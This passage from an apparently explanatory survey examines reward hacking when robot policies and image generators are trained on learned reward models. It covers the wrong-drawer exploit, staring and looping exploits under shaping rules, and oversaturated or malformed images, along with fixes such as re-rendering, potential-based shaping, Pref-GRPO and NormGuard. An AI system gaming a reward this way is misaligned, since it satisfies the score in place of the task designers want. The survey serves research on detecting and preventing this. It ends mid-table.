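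This took 120 to 512 rollouts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot, a person can label this one batch by watching the videos.

The table gives all nine predictions and the share of wrong-object failures before and after training. The comparison is with all rollouts on the drawer task and with successes on the stacking task. "Re-rendered" means a repaired version of Robometer's score.

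| Reward and setting | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer: Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer: RoboReward | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer: Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer: Robometer, second initial policy | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer: re-rendered | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
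| Stacking: target first, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking: target second, near-red decoy | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking: target first, both decoys | about .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking: re-rendered, target first | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, judged by whether the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward. The researchers made seven before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer task from each initial policy, afterwards. The check was also correct on real-robot video, where the initial policy's wrong-object failures scored .59 on average, compared with an average of .10 across all its rollouts.

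Nine out of nine is less evidence than it seems, because four of the five drawer studies share one initial policy and the four stacking studies share another. The check predicts only the direction of the change, and it covers only failures that someone has labeled and that the initial policy already produces. For example, a policy that has never touched the upper drawer would pass the check even if the reward model would give a high reward for opening it.

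### Putting the other objects back

Training for fewer rounds does not remove the problem. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. Stopping earlier would have meant fewer wrong-drawer failures but also fewer successes.

A success classifier trained for the particular task, on 384 rollouts labeled by the simulator, did help. It gave the second initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of .05, below the overall mean of .12. Training the policy on its output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked about as well. But each new task needs its own labels, which a general reward model should make unnecessary.

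Luo and colleagues propose a repair that needs no labels of success or failure. After each rollout, software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were at that moment, and renders the picture again. It then passes the new frames to Robometer with the same instruction. Unlike a mask, this keeps the other objects in the picture and removes only the evidence that they moved. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the robot opened the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed.

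On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. Successes scored .61, slightly less than before. If we use these means in the earlier illustration, again with 1/β = 2, success rises from 17% to 32% and wrong-object failures fall from 14% to 11%.

In actual training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs with the repaired reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and task success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original score. Success rates were similar, at 18.3% with the repaired reward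 and 17.5% with the original score. The trials with the repaired reward took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in conditions could have affected the comparison.

The researchers also rendered the frames a second time without moving any objects back, to check whether re-rendering alone changed the scores. Wrong-object stacks rose from 26 to between 47 and 91 out of 128 rollouts in three stacking runs, and wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512 in a drawer run. The benefit therefore came from moving the objects back.

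A simpler rule would give no reward whenever an object the task doesn't name has moved. This fails on the drawer task because a robot that opens the middle drawer nearly always nudges another one. If the rule allowed up to 1 mm of movement, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes would have lost their reward. After training under this rule, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 rollouts. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, because the policy had mostly stopped opening drawers. A looser limit might work better, but for every task a designer would have to find a limit that separates accidental nudges from real mistakes.

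Re-rendering avoids that choice but needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states. A robot learning in the real world has no such states to restore, so it could benefit only by first training in a simulated copy of its surroundings, as the policies in the real drawer trials did. Re-rendering also needs a list of the objects the instruction names, and it can erase real progress if the task requires moving something else. For "put the corn in the pot", it would put back a lid that the robot had rightly taken off.

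The repaired reward also doesn't penalize damage to objects the instruction doesn't mention. In the drawer runs, the share of all rollouts, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 percentage points, about as much as with the true reward. A robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the middle drawer would lose no reward, because the software would return the glass to its upright position in the frames before Robometer scored them.

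## Paying for every frame, for improvement or for the final frame

Most of the reward models described so far score a single image or a short clip, but a rollout can contain hundreds of images, so the designer has to choose how to turn the scores into a reward over time. A poor choice can reward an exploit even when each score is reasonable.

The simplest rule gives the agent the current score as its reward at every step. Suppose an agent has up to 200 steps to milk a cow, and milking it earns a bonus of 10 and ends the episode. The score is .1 with no cow in view, .3 with a cow in the distance and .8 right beside one. An agent that walks up to the cow and milks it at step 40 averages .45 per step, which comes to 18, or 28 with the bonus. An agent that stares at the cow from a distance, as MineCLIP's agents did, earns .3 × 200 = 60.

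The designer can instead pay for improvement, meaning the current score minus the score one step earlier. The two rules give these totals:

| Behaviour | Payment for every frame | Payment for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stare from a distance for 200 steps | 60 | 0.2 |
| Walk up and milk the cow at step 40 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Walk up, then stand beside the cow for 160 steps | 146 | 0.7 |

When every frame is rewarded, the agent earns the most by standing beside the cow without milking it, because milking ends the episode and stops the rewards. The bonus would have to exceed 42 for milking to earn more than staring, and 128 for it to earn more than standing beside the cow. Discounting doesn't solve the problem, since with γ = .99 staring is worth about 26 and milking about 21.

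Another fix is to make the reward negative at every step. If the designer subtracts 1 from each score, milking the cow earns −12, standing beside it −54 and staring −140, so the agent should finish quickly. But it may then prefer any quick ending, including a bad one. Walking off a cliff after five steps with no cow in view would earn −4.5, which is more than milking the cow earns. Using the logarithm of a success classifier's probability as the reward has the same effect in tasks where a failure can end the episode early, because the logarithm is never above zero.

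### Why a loop earns nothing

Payment for improvement is a simple case of potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding a reward that guides the agent while it learns. Let Φ(s) be any score for a state s, known as its potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

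The discounted shaping rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀, whatever route the agent takes, because the potentials of the states in between cancel. An agent that walks up to a cow, backs away and walks up again gains nothing from the detour.

In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so every policy gets the same total extra reward, −Φ₀. This can't change which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy. They traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping rewards to terms that lacked this form.

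Because real episodes are finite, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end to keep the guarantee. The last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from Φ. Shaping alone would give every policy the same total, so the agent needs another source of reward, such as the bonus for milking the cow. If the designer doesn't reset the potential, the agent keeps γᵀΦ_T, which is a reward for the final image.

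The guarantee therefore covers only the score used as the potential. If the ordinary reward comes from a success classifier, the agent still receives that reward in full for images that fool the classifier.

Leaving out the factor γ also weakens the guarantee. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals F + (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so in discounted training it includes a small extra reward for every frame. With γ = .99 and a score of .3, this extra term gives staring .003 per step, a hundredth of what staring earned before.

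### A loop at the edge of the goal

In a navigation task, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, found an exploit caused by a shaping term that was not a true difference. A simulated robot receives a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to walk to that spot. The robot steers by its camera, but the reward uses its true position, so no error in image recognition is involved. The robot earns 5 for stopping within 1 m of the goal and another 5 for facing the goal when it stops. It loses .01 per step and also receives two shaping terms:

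(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + [dₜ < 1 m] · (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ).

Here d is the distance to the goal, θ is the angle to the goal in radians, and the square bracket is 1 within 1 m of the goal and 0 elsewhere.

The distance term is a true difference, so the robot loses the reward it gained for entering the 1 m circle when it leaves. The angle term rewards turning towards the goal inside the circle but does not penalise turning away outside it. The robot learned to enter the circle, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back and enter again, without ever ending the episode. Suppose each round takes 20 steps and earns the reward for a quarter-turn, π/2 ≈ 1.57. The step penalty reduces this to 1.37, so 50 rounds in an episode of 1,000 steps earn about 69, compared with 10 for stopping correctly.

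The researchers' fix sets the angle to π, its largest possible value, whenever the robot is outside the circle, and bases the reward on the change in angle everywhere. Entering the circle at an angle θ now earns π − θ. Leaving cancels everything the robot has gained from turning, so a round trip earns no net reward.

With the original reward, the training reward jumped after about 300 million of 500 million training steps, while success in unfamiliar buildings fell sharply. The repair raised the success rate from 76.5% to 82.0%, and a score that also counts route efficiency rose from 44.1 to 58.7 out of 100. These figures come from each run's most successful checkpoint, so they don't show how far success had fallen by the end of training with the original reward.

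The repaired reward did not raise the success rate of a weaker agent, whose smaller visual network learned from scratch. The agent succeeded 60.6% of the time with the original reward and 59.9% with the repaired one, although its routes became more efficient. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed the loophole because it appears only when training is large enough.

### New maxima and noisy differences

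*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* uses a stricter rule in Minecraft. The agent receives MineCLIP's scaled score only when the score, averaged over 50 steps, reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item it is looking for. An agent that stares at an object soon stops earning reward, and approaching the object again earns nothing unless the score beats its previous maximum.

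As the paper describes it, the rule gives the whole scaled score at each new maximum, not just the increase, so a slow climb earns more than a fast one. With the paper's scaling, a single jump from 21 to 25 earns .02, but reaching 25 in 200 equal steps earns about 2, twice the reward for the item. Real scores would rarely climb so evenly. Rewarding only the increase over the old maximum would remove the incentive to climb slowly.

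Under either version, one false high score early in an episode can leave the agent without guidance for the rest of it, because the agent may never beat that score. The agent also loses no reward if it undoes its progress. The paper doesn't compare this rule with rewarding every step, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

Jiang and Lu tried a version of their size-based reward for hunting animals that rewarded improvement between frames. They report that it performed poorly and suspect that it was too sensitive to noise in the mask. To see why this is plausible, suppose the true score rises by .01 per step, and each frame's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of .05. The difference between two frames then has an error of .05 × √2 ≈ .07, about seven times the true improvement. Most of these errors cancel over a whole rollout, but they make it hard to learn which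 individual actions helped.

Hunting may add a second problem. A cow that flees after a hit looks smaller, so the agent loses reward just after doing the right thing.

### Scoring the end, or ending on a high score

In their main drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of each rollout, so a policy couldn't accumulate reward by staring or looping. Apart from a constant, this is the same as rewarding improvement without discounting, because those rewards add up to the last score minus the first. However, a policy needs to look successful only at the end, and it gets no credit for progress it has lost by then. Learning can also be slow when there is only one reward for hundreds of actions.

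The training recipe published with Robometer instead combines a per-step penalty with early stopping. The reward for each step is −1 plus the predicted progress, which lies between 0 and 1. When the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, the −1 for that step becomes 0 and the episode ends. Ending early avoids the penalties for the remaining steps, so a false success signal increases the policy's return.

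Luo and colleagues applied this rule to 4,464 drawer rollouts from the restricted version of their experiment:

| Outcome | Share with a stop signal | Mean step of the signal (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 73.4% | 295 |
| Wrong-object failure | 89.4% | 236 |
| Other failure | 1.6% | 297 |

So opening the wrong drawer triggered the stop signal more often and earlier than opening the right one. When the reward was the final success probability, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 19.5% of the time. Under the recipe, this fell to 12.5%. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 gave the same ordering.

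When the researchers fine-tuned the whole policy on the recipe's total reward, success rose by 5.7 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by about twice as much. In these runs, the stop signal affected only the reward, and the simulated robot kept moving until step 300, so the results don't show what would happen if the signal ended the episode. A robot that stopped after opening the wrong drawer would lose its chance to open the right one.

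Early stopping can still work when the detector is accurate, as Robometer was on the dish-rack task.

### Comparisons, progress and completion

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One compares the current frame with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. Another estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete. The training labels came from the order of frames in recorded demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

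The researchers then fine-tuned a robot policy in simulation with each model. They requested a score every ten steps and paid it at each step until the next request, so even the progress model paid for every frame and not for improvement. The success rates were:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Comparison | 56.6% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
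| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Each policy was trained only once, and its success rate varied by one to three points between test seeds, so these results can't establish which design is best. Even the simulator's reward added only about five points, which left little room for differences between designs.

The comparison model may have a loophole that the experiment doesn't test. It outputs the direction of a change but not its size, so the rewards are not true differences. A gripper that creeps towards an object over three comparisons and jerks back during a fourth would receive a net reward of 3 − 1 = 2 per round trip. Reusing each output for more steps can also reward movements that the model never evaluated. With 16 steps between requests, the success rate for the comparison model was 52.6%, below that of the starting policy.

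For real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model to score 60 recorded rollouts per task, then trained the policy to imitate the better ones. A rollout's score was the average of its three highest progress estimates. One wrong estimate affects this average less than it would the maximum, and a blocked view at the end matters less than if only the last frame counted. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer. Because the policy imitates recorded rollouts, it also has less opportunity to find new ones that the model scores too highly.

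### Milestones that survive a mistake

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) build potential-based shaping into a reward system called FLORA. A language model uses five demonstrations to write a program that converts the tracked positions of the gripper and objects into a potential φ. A separate success signal R is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary shaping has a drawback in long tasks. A robot that lifts an object but drops it at the last moment ends in a low-scoring state, so it earns almost the same as a robot that never touched the object. FLORA therefore divides the range of φ into equal levels, called milestones, and records the highest level m reached so far. The reward is

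r = R + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)],

where Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses for the first m milestones. Dropping the object lowers φ but not m, and lifting it again earns no second bonus.

If m counts as part of the state, both brackets have the potential-based form, and Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same. However, their proof covers a task that never ends, in which later penalties eventually cancel the bonuses. After a milestone, the second bracket equals −(1 − γ)Ψ(m) at every step until the next one. A robot that drops the object therefore keeps a benefit only if the episode ends before these penalties have cancelled the bonus. As with rewards for new maxima, one false high score can also earn a bonus for progress that never happened.

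On a real robot arm, policies trained with FLORA for 20 minutes opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 trials of each task. Policies trained with ReWiND, another learned reward, opened the box in 8 trials and inserted the peg in 5, and policies trained with the success signal alone failed every trial. After an hour of training, FLORA's policy unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 trials, while the other two never did.

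These comparisons change the whole reward model as well as the rule for giving rewards. In a separate test on two simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues kept the same potential, φ, and changed only how they turned it into reward. Training was faster and more stable with milestones than with ordinary shaping or a reward of φ at every step.

Xu and colleagues say their formulation eliminates reward hacking by construction, but this can apply only to exploits of the potential. On the real robot, the success signal came from a classifier, and a policy that fooled this classifier could still be optimal.

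They also acknowledge that the shaping penalises necessary steps backwards. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partway out before trying again, which lowers φ. The robot regains this reward on the next approach, so the retreat doesn't lower the total much. But a robot that has not yet succeeded this way may learn to keep pushing.

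## Image generators trained against image scores

An image generator usually gets a single score for the finished picture, so it can't collect more reward by stalling, as a robot rewarded at every step can. But it has far more control over what the reward model receives. A robot has to walk up to a cow to make it fill the frame, whereas a generator can draw the cow at any size, in any colour and with any number of legs.

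Reward hacking is also harder to detect in image generators, because no simulator records whether a picture is what the user wanted. Researchers therefore compare the reward with other automatic scores, a VLM's judgements or people's choices.

Many generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a few dozen steps. At each step, a network computes a velocity, which determines how much each value in the noisy picture changes. One round of reinforcement learning then works as follows:

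1. Take a prompt, such as "a photo of a cow".
2. Generate a group of images for it, with some randomness in the steps so that the images differ.
3. Score each finished image.
4. Make the steps behind above-average images more likely and the steps behind below-average ones less likely.

For example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, generated groups of eight images, each in 25 steps.

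### What different rewards produce

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open image generator Janus-Pro on three rewards. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. Grounding DINO is an object detector, and an image scores well if the detector finds the requested objects in it. ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The researchers also trained the generator on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

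Each reward mostly improved the scores that resemble it. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM made the generator match prompts better but lowered its aesthetic and human preference scores, and its scenes became simpler and less varied.

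All the rewards also led to malformed images, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with one well-formed and one malformed image for the same prompt. HPS gave the well-formed image the higher score in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149.

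This explains why combining rewards only partly helped. A sum of scores discourages an exploit only if the exploit lowers some of the scores by more than it raises the others. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", Grounding DINO gave both the well-formed image and the malformed one a full score of 1, while HPS gave them .2878 and .2893, so the malformed image had the higher sum. In training, the combined reward produced steadier and more moderate improvements than either reward alone, but the colours were still oversaturated because most of the gains came from HPS.

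A generator trained on several rewards can score nearly as well on each as one trained on that reward alone. *PromptRL* (2026) compares a generator trained on three rewards with specialists trained on one each. The combined generator scored .93 to the specialist's .97 for drawing the right objects, .96 to .98 for legible text, and 23.94 to 24.05 on PickScore, a measure of human preference.

### A penalty for malformed images

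Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. If the VLM gives "yes" the probability p_yes and "no" the probability p_no, the reward is

r = p_no / (p_no + p_yes).

As in Demo2Reward, training changes only the wording of the question. A language model rewrites the question after examining images that the VLM misjudged, and the system keeps the versions that lead the VLM to assign the highest probability to the correct labels. Training needs only about 200 labelled images. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

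ArtifactReward scored the image without artifacts higher in 80% of the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing reward model. If the tuning images overlap with these pairs, the 80% figure overstates how well the question works on new images.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained again. GPT-4o scored the results for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter generator, without and with ArtifactReward:

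| Original reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | .43 | .55 | .55 |
| HPS | .42 → .43 | .47 → .66 | .65 → .58 |
| Grounding DINO | .44 → .45 | .52 → .63 | .54 → .55 |
| ORM | .44 → .47 | .58 → .64 | .60 → .58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | .48 → .48 | .57 → .65 | .68 → .59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures less realistic than the starting model's, which counts as reward hacking even under a definition that requires true reward to fall. Adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the starting model's. However, it lowered the aesthetics score wherever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less vivid.

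Reward hacking was milder in the smaller version of the generator, which has 1 billion parameters. Training on each of the original rewards raised all three of GPT-4o's scores above the starting model's, so it helped overall despite the malformed images. Adding ArtifactReward still raised realism, for example from .45 to .58 with HPS. In the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, ArtifactReward also improved a separate measure of faithfulness to reality for every reward and both model sizes.

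### Sharp edges, strange light and uninvited people

*NORMGUARD* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes over-sharpened edges, harsh contrast and unnatural white balance in images from generators trained on PickScore or HPSv2, a version of HPS. The variance of brightness within an image rose by 24% and 46% in the two settings measured. *AsyncDiff* (2025) finds that some image scores rise with extra local detail but barely change with faint noise and similar flaws, which may explain the sharpening.

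The direction of the colour shift depends on the reward model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on HPSv2 oversaturated the images, and quality collapsed around step 160 while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward, a VLM-based scorer, made the images unnaturally dark. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses finer categories, grading images separately for exaggerated texture, excess sharpness, irrelevant details and grid patterns.

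A reward model may also give high scores to attractive content that nobody requested. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, a newer preference model, the generator added a person to the scene and still received a high score. This is a single example, but the same training also lowered the generator's average short-prompt score on UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following, from 61.0 to 58.8.

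### Is the requested object larger or repeated?

A generator trained on a detector's score could plausibly enlarge the requested object, draw it several times or remove everything around it. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this with Grounding DINO and ORM, which led to scenes centred on the object and often to duplicated or distorted objects. They based these observations on sample pictures and did not measure the size or number of the objects, or how empty the backgrounds were.

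The closest measurements concern counting. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had people label images for prompts such as "three deer". CLIP scored a correct image above an incorrect one only 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a CLIP reward does little to discourage extra objects. Wang and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 lowered counting accuracy from 71.6% to 62.8%, but this figure doesn't distinguish too many objects from too few.

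A simple, direct test would be to run a segmentation model on images generated before and after training and compare the target's apparent size.

### How tiny differences become large updates

The update step can make a small bias in the reward model matter more. As described at the start, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The table does this for four images with nearly equal scores and for four with very different ones:

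| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal scores | .300 | .301 | .302 | .303 |
| Minus the mean, .3015 | −.0015 | −.0005 | +.0005 | +.0015 |
| Divided by the spread, .00112 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Very different scores | .20 | .40 | .60 | .80 |
| Minus the mean, .50 | −.30 | −.10 | +.10 | +.30 |
| Divided by the spread, .224 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

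Both groups end up with the same advantages, although the differences in the first group are 200 times smaller. If image 4 scored .003 more than image 1 only because its colours were slightly stronger, training pushes the generator towards stronger colours as much as if image 4 had been far better.

Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and show that the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. A consistent preference for strong colours then pushes the generator in the same direction in every group. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and reward hacking appeared sooner in training on HPSv2, as this explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two reward models, which also differ in other ways.

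### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, replaces scores with comparisons. A VLM compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate,

wᵢ = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. The algorithm then normalises the win rates as before.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, on several rewards and tested how well it followed 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

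| Reward | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 |

Pref-GRPO also did best on all four measures of image quality, and its sample images showed neither the saturated colours nor the dark style.

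Wang and colleagues say that win rates help by spreading the rewards further apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the algorithm also divides by the spread of the win rates. If four images are compared without ties, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same advantages as in the table above. If the comparisons always favour the darker image, the generator will still learn to make its images darker.

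Using win rates changes the result when one score stands out. For images with scores of .300, .301, .302 and .320, the last image's advantage is 1.73 when calculated from the scores but only 1.34 when calculated from win rates. Win rates therefore limit how strongly training favors an image that one reward model vastly overrates.

The fifth row of the table shows the effect of win rates alone, because it uses the same reward model as the row above. Switching to win rates made the sample images noticeably less dark in style but added only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came with the pairwise judge, which is a different VLM. The switch may therefore explain much of the improvement in style, but better judgements probably explain most of the improvement in following prompts.

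The main drawback is the extra computation. Scoring takes 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. Adding a CLIP reward to Pref-GRPO raised the prompt-following score to 70.0 but slightly lowered all the image-quality scores.

### Contrasting prompts

Kim and colleagues' TextNorm corrects the score and keeps the update rule unchanged. For "a photo of two dogs", it also scores the image against prompts such as "a photo of three dogs". It then applies a softmax across the scores, as MineDojo does, but doesn't subtract the probability expected from guessing. Bright colours that raise every score equally therefore don't increase the reward. A language model writes the contrasting prompts, guided by examples of common mistakes such as wrong numbers or missing objects.

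The full method combines two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore. For some prompts, it also subtracts the variance of their normalised scores, multiplied by a constant. This penalty lowers the reward for an image wrongly scored highly by only one model. If the constant is 1, scores of .9 and .1 give a reward of .5 − .16 = .34, while two scores of .5 give .5.

On the counting prompts, TextNorm ranked a correct image above an incorrect one with a probability of .807, compared with .731 for PickScore, the best single model. Over all prompts, adding contrasting prompts to PickScore raised this probability from .764 to .780, and adding the second model and the penalty raised it to .822. Using random prompts instead of contrasting ones lowered it to .641.

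People also compared images from fine-tuned generators. When the generator learned by imitating its own best images, people preferred TextNorm's images about twice as often for matching the prompt, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, prompt matching improved even more, but image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mostly ignored it. A reward that cancels what all prompts have in common may also cancel general signs of a good picture.

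### Limiting the length of the velocity

In the generators Pan and colleagues studied, the KL penalty is proportional to ‖v − v₀‖², where v is the trained model's velocity and v₀ is the starting model's. The penalty is the same for all changes of the same size, including those that improve the picture.

Pan and colleagues found one particular change behind the sharp edges and harsh contrast. Training on image scores made the velocities 5% to 15% longer. If the velocity is 10% too long at every step but points in the right direction, the average squared value in the generator's internal version of the finished picture rises by about 20%. Their remedy, NormGuard, adds a penalty only for excess length:

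λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖²) / ‖v₀‖²).

Suppose v₀ is (1, 0). Lengthening it to (1.2, 0) and turning it to (0.98, 0.20) both give a squared distance of about 0.04, so the KL penalty is the same. NormGuard adds a penalty of 0.44λ for the lengthening and none for the turn.

Shortening the velocities after training barely changed the reward, and the images still looked over-sharpened and badly lit.

In seven combinations of generator, training method and reward, two VLM judges chose images made with NormGuard more often than images made without it. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, chose the NormGuard images in 47% to 73% of comparisons and the others in 20% to 47%. A detector of AI-generated images scored the NormGuard images as more realistic in six of the seven combinations. The reward changed little, by −.004 to +.011.

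One set of runs compares NormGuard with early stopping and KL penalties:

| Training | PickScore reward | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 160 steps | .898 | .259 |
| No penalty, 200 steps | .905 | .240 |
| Weak KL penalty | .900 | .270 |
| KL penalty ten times stronger | .903 | .256 |
| NormGuard, 200 steps | .910 | .274 |
| NormGuard and weak KL penalty | .911 | .278 |
| NormGuard and stronger KL penalty | .899 | .329 |

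NormGuard with the stronger KL penalty produced the most realistic images, but its reward was about .01 lower than that of NormGuard alone. The stronger KL penalty on its own produced less realistic images than the weak one, which suggests that small differences here are partly due to chance.

None of this measures diversity, which a KL penalty might preserve better. NormGuard also doesn't address wrong content, such as a person the prompt didn't ask for. Pan and colleagues developed it for training methods that compare velocities directly. They leave its use with Flow-GRPO, the algorithm Pref-GRPO builds on, to future work.

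### A separate target for each prompt

Some prompts allow higher scores than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that generators resort to exploits when training pushes every prompt towards the same target. It criticises losses of the form C − Σ wₖRₖ, where C is a constant, Rₖ is the score from reward model k and wₖ is its weight. The problem is that this loss always rewards a higher score, even when the image is already as good as the prompt allows. C can't cause this, since a constant has no effect on the gradient.

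Their method generates 50 images for each prompt with the starting model and scores them with four reward models. It keeps an image unless another scores at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. The scores of the remaining images form the prompt's Pareto front. In training, the generator produces new images, and an optimal transport calculation matches their scores to points on the front with the smallest total gap. The loss is that gap, so it shrinks as the scores approach the front. Comparing scores with each prompt's own front resembles dividing a wake's size in the frame by the best achievable size, because both account for what each case allows.

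The method also uses a VLM to check for early signs of reward hacking, remove the reward model responsible and return training to an earlier checkpoint. The remaining reward models then update the front as the generator improves. Unlike the other methods here, this one passes the reward models' gradients directly to the generator instead of estimating the effect of the score by trial and error.

One reward model is not enough because raising its score can lower the others. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. With the full method, 17.1% of images beat the starting model's on all four scores and 2.4% did worse on all four. The best figures among the other methods compared were 13.7% and 2.6%. Human judges preferred the full method's images in 76% of comparisons with the starting model and in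 61% of comparisons with a generator trained only on the strongest reward model.

The separate targets may not be the main reason. With fixed targets alone, only 7.4% of images improved on all four scores and 7.2% got worse on all four, which is worse than an ordinary weighted sum of the scores (13.4% and 2.6%). Adding the VLM that removes unreliable reward models brought the figures to 14.9% and 4.3%. Calculating the targets takes two hours, about 12% of the training time. The method also improves each score less than training on that score alone does. Its images beat the starting model's on HPS 62% of the time, compared with 88% after training on HPS alone.

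### Written rules

Kao and colleagues replace the preference score with a short list of plain-language rules. AutoRubric-T2I, their method, starts with 256 pairs of images for which people have chosen the better one. A VLM explains each choice and turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other images. A regression then selects the rules that best predict people's choices, gives each a positive weight and discards the rest. The system finds pairs that the remaining rules get wrong, writes new rules for them and repeats the selection.

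The reward for an image is

r = Σ wⱼ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image satisfies rule j, and wⱼ is the rule's weight. A designer can see which rules an image fails, which a single preference score does not reveal.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 and on rules learned from HPSv3's preference data. The table gives its scores on two tests of prompt following:

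| Test | Starting model | HPSv3 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
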